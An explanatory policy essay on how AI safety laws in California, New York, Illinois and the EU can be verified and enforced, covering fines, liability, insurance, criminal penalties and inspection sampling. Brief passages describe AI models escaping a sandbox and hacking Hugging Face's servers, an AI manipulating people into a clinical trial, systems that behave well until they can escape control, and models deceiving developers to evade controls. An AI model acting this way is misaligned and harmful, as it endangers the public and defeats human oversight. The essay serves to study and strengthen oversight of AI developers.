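# Verifying and enforcing rules on AI developers when one violation could be catastrophic

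## Rules on AI developers and the problem of the single catastrophic violation

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For some years, the main limits on how these companies handled catastrophic risks were their own promises, but the European Union and three American states have now legislated. Rules require a way to tell whether companies follow them (verification) and a way to make companies comply (enforcement). Tax offices, environmental agencies and nuclear inspectors have done both for decades, mostly to keep violations rare and penalize those that occur.

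That aim fits AI developers imperfectly. If the warnings about advanced AI are right, one violation could do irreversible harm, and the people responsible may be able to hide it until discovering it would no longer help. A system that works well on average may still fail to prevent that violation.

### Who the rules cover, and from when

The oldest rules are the ones AI companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These documents describe how a company will test new models for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take if it finds them. American state law now calls them frontier AI frameworks. The early ones were voluntary, but METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, notes in its guide to the new laws that the commitments have become legally binding. A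 large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could therefore train a frontier model and carry only the lighter duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds.

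SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements don't apply until 1 January 2028.

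The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. The Commission was reviewing that figure in May 2026. Its AI Office can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, as METR explains. Developers have had to comply with the rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

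These numbers count FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the state laws include operations from any later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. If one H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing capacity, completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips a little over three months. The amount of computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for how dangerous it is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats compute thresholds as a first filter, to be followed by a proper risk assessment.

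### Rules, standards and violations

How precisely a requirement is worded matters a great deal. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard (Schuett and colleagues, who use this example, call the second a "principle"). For AI, their example of a rule is that a developer must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and their example of a principle is that frontier systems should be safe and secure. The Californian and New York legislatures both declare that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", which is also a standard, but the declaration is in the legislative findings and carries no penalty.

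A rule is easier to enforce than a principle because an inspector can compare what the company did with what the text requires. With a principle, the inspector may see everything and still not know whether a violation has taken place. Schuett and colleagues nevertheless recommend that regulators start mostly with principles, under close oversight, and move towards rules over time. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, so rules written today may soon be obsolete or encourage box-ticking. This is a problem when a single violation could be catastrophic, because the requirements that are easiest to check are the ones regulators know least well how to write.

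Developers write the frameworks that bind them, so conduct that is a violation at a company with a precise framework can be lawful at a company with a vague one. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Verification means gathering evidence that lets an outsider judge whether a company has kept a rule, such as "no training run above this size without approval". For example, an inspector might compare records of chip use with the list of approvals. Monitoring is continuous observation, such as with a meter that records the chips' activity. A company may monitor its own chips for years without giving outsiders any means of verification, because nobody outside sees the readings.

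Schuett and colleagues distinguish enforcement measures that penalise past conduct, such as fines, liability or taking a system off the market, from those that act in advance, such as requiring a licence or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). If the harm is irreversible, a fine protects people only to the extent that the threat of it deters violations. Otherwise, protection has to come from measures taken in advance or from detecting a violation early enough to stop the harm.

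The evidence of a violation depends on what the company did. In *forbidden development*, a company trains a model it has no permission to train, for example by starting a run above a certain size without the required approval. None of the four laws has quite that rule. The nearest provision is in New York and Illinois, where from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That provision requires a filing, not approval of each run. A company can go further in its own framework, for example by promising to halt training at some danger threshold until better safeguards exist, and breaking that promise would then break the law.

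In *covert misuse*, someone inside a company secretly uses a model that the company may lawfully have for a forbidden purpose. An executive with a few trusted engineers might use an unreleased model to break into a government's computers, or might give it a secret loyalty by training it to serve one person or group without its users' knowledge. The state laws require frameworks to address catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, but their definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that an insider closely directs throughout therefore seems to fall outside the clause, although ordinary criminal law would still apply.

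The remaining kind of violation is *concealment* of a danger or an incident. Suppose a company's testers find that a model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and the company omits the finding from its published summary of the risk assessment. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and they set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. People who train a forbidden model or misuse a lawful one will usually conceal it as well. Concealment can also be the only violation, because the danger may have arisen by accident.

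### Why a high compliance rate is not enough

A hypothetical company runs 10,000 large computing jobs a year. Each job is a block of work given to a group of chips, such as training a model, adjusting one already trained, testing one, or generating data. This year 9,999 of the jobs are lawful and one is forbidden, but nobody outside the company knows whether a forbidden job exists, let alone which one it is. The company's compliance rate is 99.99 per cent, which would be excellent in most fields of regulation.

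The case for thinking it is not good enough runs as follows.

1. Ordinary enforcement lowers the average number of violations.
2. A single violation may cause irreversible harm.
3. A single hidden act leaves few traces.
4. Penalties cannot grow in proportion to the harm.
5. So a high compliance rate is not enough.

The claim about averages is the least controversial. If *n* violations each do harm *h*, the total harm is *nh*, and a regulator who halves the number of violations halves the harm. The remaining harm is regrettable but bearable. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes this point about greenhouse gases. Dangerous concentrations take time to build up, the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape.

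In that paper, Bostrom is mainly concerned with technologies for which none of this is true. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger preventive policing and global governance than it has now. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In one of his scenarios, a semi-skilled team of five could produce a biological agent in a year, and a single release would be enough to kill billions. If that were possible, Bostrom thinks, somebody would probably do it within a few years. Keeping the average number of such teams low would not help, because one team could cause the catastrophe.

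Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical in his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he worried that reasoning from extreme cases makes for bad law and bad policy. The lack of such data matters less for frontier developers, who are few and large and already have the technology in question. The worry about bad law is harder to dismiss, because rules designed around the worst imaginable job also burden the other 9,999, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely the worst one is.

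The argument also depends on how severe the catastrophe is. The state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident near that threshold would be terrible, but courts and insurers have dealt with losses of that size before, and regulators could learn from it. The argument rests mainly on much larger catastrophes, such as one affecting 15 per cent of humanity, which is over a billion people.

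A company that breaks the rules repeatedly is more likely to be caught than one that breaks them once, and much ordinary enforcement relies on this. Suppose each violation has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, independently of the others. A company that commits *k* violations then gets caught at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ, which is 64 per cent for 20 violations and 95 per cent for 60. A company that commits one violation has only a 5 per cent chance of being caught. A single violation also gives investigators no pattern to notice, and there may be no earlier victim to complain.

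A company can lose at most what it owns, and the statutes cap fines far below that. The harm has no such limit, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court left to impose a penalty. Bostrom goes further and argues that, for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because some people would act destructively whatever happened to them. This describes companies rather poorly, since their managers mostly want money and standing and want to avoid prison. Companies more closely resemble the powerful actors he discusses elsewhere in the paper, whose incentives push them towards a dangerous act. He imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a nuclear test had a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and suggests they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the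 bomb first. A developer that believes a rival is close behind could reason in the same way, and a fine would have little effect on its decision.

Even with a compliance rate of 99.99 per cent, a violation can still be likely in any given year. If each of the year's 10,000 jobs has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being forbidden, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Reducing that to about 1 per cent would take a compliance rate of 99.9999 per cent.

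If only one in a hundred forbidden jobs ends in disaster, the original rate of 99.99 per cent gives one company a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 1 per cent. For ten such companies over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is again 63 per cent.

Ordinary enforcement is still worthwhile. When the chance of catastrophe is small, halving the rate of violations roughly halves that chance too. But regulators normally correct their mistakes by counting the violations they find and tightening enforcement when there are too many. That method fails when the first violation may be the catastrophic one, and a long clean record may mean either that nobody broke the rules or that nobody has found the violations.

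### The objection that catastrophes take many steps

One objection is that this argument is unrealistic, because catastrophes usually take months of work, many chips and many people, so the violation is spread over time and leaves traces. The run of 10²⁶ operations described above would occupy 30,000 chips for three months, with the power supply and engineers to match. Each week would give someone another chance to notice it. If a weekly check had a 20 per cent chance of exposing the run, twelve independent checks would expose it with probability 1 − 0.8¹², or 93 per cent.

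This is a good objection, and for some violations it is close to decisive. Even Bostrom allows that the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long it takes to put the dangerous technology to destructive use, how observable the actions are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. When the violation is a very large training run, the first two factors favour the objection. The third is more of a problem for it, because an unapproved run may look physically identical to an approved one. An inspector who sees 30,000 busy chips still needs to know what the company had permission to do with them. The figure of 93 per cent also depends on the checks being independent. If whatever hides the run in the first week hides it every week, twelve checks are little more likely to find it than one. A discovery in the twelfth week is also useful only if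 the harm has not yet happened.

The objection therefore applies best to large-scale forbidden development. It applies less well when the forbidden work is a small modification of an existing model, because most of the computation and staff time went into the earlier, lawful training run.

Covert misuse is the hardest kind of violation to catch while it is still being prepared. By the time an insider misuses a finished model, the company has already done the long, conspicuous part of the work openly. What remains may need few people and little computing power, and may look much like ordinary use of the model by thousands of colleagues. The misuse can still take many steps, particularly if it requires action in the outside world, but those steps may happen where nobody monitoring AI developers would look. A secret loyalty could persist for months in a model that many people use every day.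 That leaves plenty of time to discover it, but the time helps only if there is something to observe.

Concealing a test result requires no chips, but it often requires months of silence, usually from several people, since one person ran the test and another read the result. The traces are in documents and memories, so employees are a much better source of evidence than computing hardware.

The forbidden job among the 10,000 could be many times larger than the others and run for months. In that case the many-steps objection mostly holds, and the hard part is establishing what the company had permission to run. But the forbidden job could also be of ordinary size and length, such as a brief adjustment to an existing model, and differ from the other 9,999 only in its purpose.

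## Why fines and liability deter too little

A regulator who expects to miss most violations can try to compensate by imposing heavier penalties on those it catches. This works fairly well for illegal parking. For a violation that could do a trillion dollars of harm, the fine would have to be about five million times the maximum under California's SB 53, which is more than almost any company could pay.

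### How large the fine would have to be

Suppose a company gains *g* from a violation that does harm *h* to everyone else, and has a chance *p* of having to pay a fine *f*. A company that cares only about its average profit will go ahead if *g* is greater than *pf*. If the fine equals *h/p*, then *pf* equals *h*, and the company goes ahead only when it gains more than everyone else loses. In their economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace this formula back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

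The chance that a company pays for a violation, *p*, is lower than the chance that the violation is detected, because an official still has to bring a case and a court has to decide against the company. If outsiders find half of all violations, officials sue over half of those, and courts impose a fine in 80 per cent of the suits, *p* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2.

With *p* at 0.2 and harm of $1 trillion, the formula gives a fine of $5 trillion. That would be nearly three times the value of Anthropic, which was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

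Gary Becker extended this reasoning in a 1968 article on crime and punishment, which revived economists' interest in the subject. Inspectors cost money, while a fine only transfers it. A government can therefore double the fine, halve the chance of imposing it, and get the same deterrence for less money. On this view, the best fine is the largest possible one. This approach stops working once the fine reaches its limit, which it does almost immediately when the harm is catastrophic.

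The *h/p* formula also treats the fine as a price, so a company may still break the rule if it expects to gain more than the harm it causes. That makes sense for ordinary pollution, but a legislature that forbids something outright usually wants nobody to do it, however profitable it is. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, note that a society which gave no weight to violators' gains would want more deterrence, and possibly complete deterrence. Complete deterrence requires a fine above *g/p*, where *g* is the violator's gain, regardless of the harm. If a violation would earn a company $10 billion and *p* is 0.2, any fine above $50 billion is enough. That is much more attainable than $5 trillion, although the regulator now has to guess what the violation is worth to the company.

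### What a company has to lose

Economists call a violator "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might do, and Shavell analysed the problem in a 1986 article. If a company's total wealth is *W*, the largest average fine it can face is *pW*, and the threat deters only violations that would gain it less than that. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, with *p* at 0.2, *pW* is $350 billion, or about a third of the harm in the example. (If the authorities could also seize whatever the violation earned, the threshold would be *pW*/(1 − *p*), or about $440 billion.)

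Few violations would earn a company $350 billion, and a credible threat to take everything the company owns would deter a violation that would earn it $10 billion even if *p* were only 0.6 per cent. For the largest developers, the limit on wealth therefore matters less than the comparison with *h/p* suggests.

This limit matters more for smaller developers, and for any developer that thinks it is losing a race. A company worth $5 billion faces an average fine of at most $1 billion. The relevant *W* is what the company would be worth if it obeyed the rule. If managers expect that a rival will overtake them if they obey, reducing their company's value to $50 billion, they have only that much to lose, whatever the current share price, and *pW* falls to $10 billion. The same managers may think that winning would be worth trillions. Market value also overstates what a court could collect, because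 much of it reflects expected future profits, which would shrink as soon as the company was in serious trouble.

The law professor Weil also points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. Polinsky and Shavell call the missing incentive marginal deterrence and illustrate it with a kidnapper deciding whether also to kill the victim. If a $2 trillion accident would bankrupt a developer, a $20 trillion accident would cost it nothing more, so liability gives it no reason to spend money on making the worst accidents less severe.

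Raising penalties beyond what companies can pay may backfire. Craswell (1999) warns in *Deterrence and Damages* that the prospect of very large penalties can encourage firms to operate with less capital, so that there is less for a court to take.

All of this assumes that a court will still be able to impose the penalty, which some violators might intend to prevent. Suppose a group inside a company tries to use its models to seize power, and success would put the group beyond the reach of the law. If the attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and a failed attempt leads to punishment with probability *p*, the overall chance of punishment is (1 − *s*)*p*. If *p* is 0.2, a 10 per cent chance of success reduces the chance of punishment only slightly, to 18 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of success reduces it to 2 per cent, and the *pW* of a $1.75 trillion company falls from $350 billion to $35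 billion. People who are confident of success are presumably also the most likely to try. Successful attempts cause the worst harm and are never punished, so any deterrence has to come from punishing the attempts that fail.

Accidents differ in one respect, because managers would suffer from a global disaster along with everyone else. This gives them a reason for caution that no fine could strengthen. But their share of the harm is tiny, and they may believe that a disaster is unlikely.

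### What the statutes allow

The fines in the new American laws are far below what companies can pay. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. The Illinois General Assembly's bill sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the National Law Review gives the same amounts for the act as signed. Any company that counts as a large frontier developer takes in $1 million of revenue in under eighteen hours. If *p*, the probability of being fined, is 0.2, the expected fine is at most $200,000, or $600,000 for a repeat violation in Illinois. Even a certain fine of $1 million would not deter a company that stood to gain more than that.

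Illinois has a separate penalty for developing or operating a frontier model without the required disclosure statement. It is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

Californian legislators had considered larger sums. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run that used $1 billion of computation, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

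The EU's fines can be much larger. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million, and if *p* is 0.2, the expected fine would be €180 million. That is enough to deter a violation worth €100 million to the company, but not one worth €1 billion. The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement, so many fines would presumably be lower.

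These laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, and legislators may never have expected the fines alone to prevent a catastrophe. Other laws still apply, and an incident in July 2026 has begun to show how much they can do. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards when they escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both Californian bills, thought the gap was a mistake.

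California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI on 16 November, under older law. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, in breach of a statute against unfair and fraudulent business practices (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

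Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he objects to. Losing those profits is a larger threat than a $1 million fine, but it cannot deter a violation by itself. A violator who gains *g* and risks losing only that gain, with probability *p*, still keeps (1 − *p*)*g* on average. If *p* is 0.2, that is 80 per cent of the gain.

The chance of a lawsuit also depends on who is allowed to bring one. Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's civil penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private suits under their acts, while California's act has no express bar. Private victims may also not want to sue. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) points out that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which was a rational choice for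 a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

A violation that is easy to see may also go unpunished. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including ones for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is correct, anyone with a web browser could have detected the violations, but the maximum penalty would still be $1 million for each one.

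### Who inside the company pays

The formula weighs a company's gains and losses, but the people who make its decisions can have different gains and losses of their own. Suppose the company with a turnover of €30 billion would gain €100 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model a month early. Its average fine is €180 million, so the violation would cost it €80 million on average, and a well-informed board would forbid it. But the manager responsible for the release gets a €5 million bonus for meeting the date and owns 0.1 per cent of the shares, so the manager's share of that loss is only €80,000. Even if the company took back the bonus whenever it had to pay a fine, the manager would come out nearly €4 million ahead on average.

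A large enough fine on the company helps somewhat, because it gives the company a reason to supervise the manager. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a firm that expects to pay for harm will write contracts and monitor its employees to prevent it. But the firm can impose only financial penalties, and it cannot take more from an employee than the employee has. Someone who hopes to gain political power from a secret loyalty, or who thinks a project will save the world, may not care about the money.

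Supervision can also expose the company to fines. A developer that investigates itself thoroughly may find violations that nobody else would have found, and its own records then become evidence against it. Polinsky and Shavell describe a partial remedy, in which a company that reports itself pays slightly less than the fine it would otherwise face on average. In the example, it would pay just under €180 million instead of €900 million. This gives the company a small reason to report and hardly weakens deterrence. Early reports may also allow somebody to limit the harm, as with an oil spill. But a company will accept the offer only if it believes that *p* is as high as 0.2. If it thinks *p* is 0.02, staying silent costs it €18 million on average, while reporting costs about ten times as much.

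### Damages for near misses

Because a developer's wealth is limited, Weil proposes making it pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages for the larger risk as well as compensation for the actual injury. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough willing participants, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate those people and also pay punitive damages for releasing a system whose hidden aims might have led to something much worse.

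Whether damages for near misses deter enough depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If there are *N*, and each leads to a successful suit with probability *q*, awarding *h*/(*Nq*) in each successful suit makes the developer pay for the whole harm, *h*, on average. For a harm of $1 trillion, with *q* at 0.2 and 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, each award would be $5 billion. With only 10 near misses, each would be $500 billion, which the developer may again be unable to pay. Weil uses the same two ratios to make this point, and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to fall back on something like the approval system for new drugs.

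This idea is promising for accidents, and it would give companies a reason to care about risks they now have financial grounds to ignore. It would do less about covert violations, because a company that hides a violation will usually hide the near misses too. The ratio could also be low for the most worrying AI systems. Weil himself describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, and such a system would give little or no warning.

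Courts would also need to learn about near misses, and current reporting rules do little to help. Under SB 53, most categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury, or harm already caused by a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When the legislature reduced the fines, it also narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in actual harm. Someone would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was, which Weil accepts will require better methods than now exist.

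### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which helps most with small companies. A developer with $2 billion of its own and $10 billion of cover can pay for six times as much harm as it could alone. The insurer will also want to examine the developer's precautions before setting the premium, which puts some pressure on the developer before any harm occurs.

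Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can get compensation quickly, but the cap does nothing to limit the harm. Kierans and colleagues still see the act as a useful model, because the offer of capped liability could persuade AI companies to accept certification and better documentation. Weil disagrees, arguing that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for making developers treat catastrophic risk as their own. Weil seems to be right about deterrence, because if insurers will cover at most $10 billion, compulsory insurance adds less than 1 per cent to what a $1.75 trillion company could already pay.

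Insurance is also poorly suited to deliberate violations, because insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing and can base premiums only on conduct they can observe.

### Prison, and a duty to prevent harm

Prison can deter people whom fines don't reach. Polinsky and Shavell prefer fines because prisons are expensive, but they recommend prison when an employee could do more harm than the employee could ever pay for, even if the company can pay the whole fine. The manager in the earlier example expected to gain about €5 million. If that manager would demand €30 million to spend five years in prison, a 20 per cent chance of that sentence is equivalent to losing €6 million, so the violation is no longer worthwhile.

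American courts already convict senior officers in some circumstances without proof that they committed the violation or knew about it. Slabe cites two Supreme Court cases that upheld such convictions, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), although an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation had a defence. In Australia, where Slabe worked on workplace manslaughter laws, an officer whose negligence causes a worker's death can get up to 25 years in prison.

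Slabe proposes a corporate offence for AI, modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, with internal use counting as deployment, and that the system caused harm above some threshold. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. He rejects strict criminal liability, under which precautions would be no defence, partly because courts would convict careful laboratories along with negligent ones.

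Putting the burden of proof on the company is an improvement because the company has the evidence. It raises *p* by making convictions easier, without requiring more detection. But the offence still requires harm to have happened, so a forbidden training run that has harmed nobody would not qualify. Slabe also expects convictions to be rare and hopes mainly to change how the industry behaves. Personal liability for officers would go further, but it too would not deter an insider who expected to end up controlling the courts.

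### Penalties before any harm

The most direct response is to punish the dangerous act whether or not it leads to harm. Polinsky and Shavell compare a fine for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with a fine for the spill that follows if the tank bursts. In principle, either fine can deter equally well, but the fine for the tank can be much smaller because it only has to equal the average harm from using a bad tank.

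If an unapproved training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. A fine based on that figure should be $50 billion if the probability *p* that a violator is penalised is 0.2, instead of the $5 trillion needed if the fine is imposed only after the harm occurs. A very large developer could pay $50 billion, and the authorities could collect it before a catastrophe disrupted the courts. In a 1984 article, Shavell listed injurers' inability to pay and their chance of escaping suit among the reasons to regulate before harm occurs instead of relying on liability afterwards.

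The right fine is hard to set because nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe from such a run is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and the fine would differ by a factor of a hundred between the two. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that an act may be harder to detect than the harm it causes, as speeding is harder to detect than a crash. If *p*, the chance of detection, is 0.02 for a harmless-looking training run, the fine goes back up to $500 billion.

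A government can instead remove the violator's ability to do harm, for example by withdrawing its licence. This works by stopping the company from acting, so the severity of the measure does not have to compensate for the violators who escape. Somebody still has to identify the company first, unless a physical mechanism prevents the violation.

### The chance of a penalty and its size

If fines cannot rise any further, the remaining option is to raise *p*. Craswell gives the example of a violation that does $5 million of harm and has a 25 per cent chance of punishment. The formula gives a fine of $20 million. If the firm can pay only $10 million, doubling the chance of punishment to 50 per cent restores full deterrence. By the same calculation, a company worth $1.75 trillion would pay, on average, the full cost of a $1 trillion harm if *p* were about 57 per cent.

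In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught has a more consistent effect than the severity of the sentence. Polinsky and Shavell suggest this may be because the first years in prison are the worst, given the stigma and the shock, and because many people care little about years that are far in the future. Doubling a sentence from ten years to twenty would then add much less than twice the deterrence. Most of this evidence is about ordinary crime, and executives who plan years ahead may respond differently.

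Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, and that belief may take time to catch up with a change in enforcement. An inspectorate that becomes twice as effective deters few additional violations until developers notice. They may then adapt their behavior to the inspections, which is a separate problem.

Enforcement mistakes also reduce deterrence. Suppose the authorities investigate guilty and innocent companies with the same probability *p*, wrongly clear a fraction *a* of the guilty ones they investigate, and wrongly fine a fraction *c* of the innocent ones. If the fine is *f*, obeying the law reduces a company's expected fine by (1 − *a* − *c*)*pf*. If they clear 20 per cent of the guilty and fine 10 per cent of the innocent, an expected fine of €180 million deters only as much as one of €126 million would without mistakes. Vague rules make both kinds of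 mistake more likely.

Craswell's main argument is that the *h/p* formula is often unnecessary, because it assumes that *p* stays the same however the firm behaves. He imagines a firm with a 1 per cent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. A change in its operations would reduce the damage to $5 million, saving society an average of $10,000. If the firm always has a 25 per cent chance of paying, the change saves it only $2,500, and the law has to multiply damages by four to give it the right incentive. But if the change also reduces its chance of paying to 10 per cent, perhaps because prosecutors are lenient towards firms that make an effort, its average payment falls from $15,000 to $5,000. The firm then saves the same $10,000 as society, so no multiplier is needed.

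This result means that moderate fines can work in ordinary regulation if better conduct reliably lowers the chance of a penalty. When violations are covert, better conduct may raise that chance, because a developer that tests its models carefully and publishes what it finds gives prosecutors more evidence than one that avoids looking for problems. In Craswell's example, if the firm's chance of paying *rose* from 10 to 25 per cent when it improved its operations, its average payment would rise from $6,000 to $12,500, and it would do better to leave the tank alone. Multiplying every fine by the same number would strengthen the incentive not to improve.

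### Compliance without fear of a penalty

The calculations so far describe a company that would break any rule if doing so were profitable on average. Most people and companies are not like that. Polinsky and Shavell observe that people obey rules partly to avoid feeling guilty and partly to avoid the disapproval of others. They add that these motives are not enough by themselves, because the gains from bad conduct can outweigh the guilt and people can't disapprove of conduct they don't see.

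A legal ban could have a large effect even if its penalties were too small to deter violations on their own. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers an international agreement that would make certain kinds of AI research illegal. He expects that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would together reduce the effort going into frontier research to about 1–10 per cent of its previous level. He calls this figure informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is, so it is not an estimate of what people would do without any threat.

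Even so, Scher seems right that making the research illegal would reduce it. Investors do not usually fund openly illegal research, and large companies have lawyers who would stop it. If frontier research now took the equivalent of 10,000 full-time researchers, Scher's range would leave between 100 and 1,000. Those who remained would find it much harder to get chips, money and colleagues, and progress would probably slow a great deal.

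But the researchers who remained would include those who cared least about the law or felt most certain that they were right to break it, and some might have government backing. A company that has promised not to train a certain kind of model has the same problem. Nearly all of its staff may keep the promise without thinking about the fine, but a chief executive who wants to break the promise can choose which employees to ask.

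## What inspections can prove when violations are rare

To raise the chance of a penalty, regulators have to find more violations, and they usually look for them by inspecting. They can seldom inspect everything, so they examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. This works well when violations are common but badly when they are rare.

The simplest calculations assume that forbidden jobs are scattered at random among lawful ones, like faulty bulbs in a factory's output. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes this kind of quality control from inspecting someone who breaks the rules on purpose and plans around the inspector. A developer that can choose when to act will usually be harder to catch, so calculations that assume randomness tend to overstate the chance of detection.

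### Sampling

The hypothetical company described earlier runs 10,000 computing jobs a year. Suppose inspectors pick 100 of them at random, or 1 per cent, and always recognise a forbidden job when they see one. If 100 of the year's jobs are forbidden, each pick has a 1 per cent chance of being one of them, so the inspectors have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If only one job is forbidden, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

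If each check has a chance *q* of finding a violation, *n* independent checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to audits of whether a company's staff still understand the research that AI systems produce for them. These audits are mainly meant to catch a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of all possible audits would turn up a failure, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent would turn up a failure, the same confidence would take 459 audits. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding a single forbidden job among 10,000, inspectors would have to examine 9,900 jobs.

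The paper therefore recommends that when failures are rare, inspectors rely on risk cues and look where trouble seems most likely. If a reliable cue narrowed the search to 500 jobs, including the forbidden one, 100 inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it instead of 1 per cent. But a bad cue could steer every inspection away from the violation.

Inspectors also miss some defects in the things they inspect. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a company with 20 controls (internal safeguards such as limits on who can open a file). An auditor inspects 8 of them and recognises a defective one 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a particular defective control is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 per cent, in one audit and 1 − (1 − 0.32)³, or 68.6 per cent, over three annual audits.

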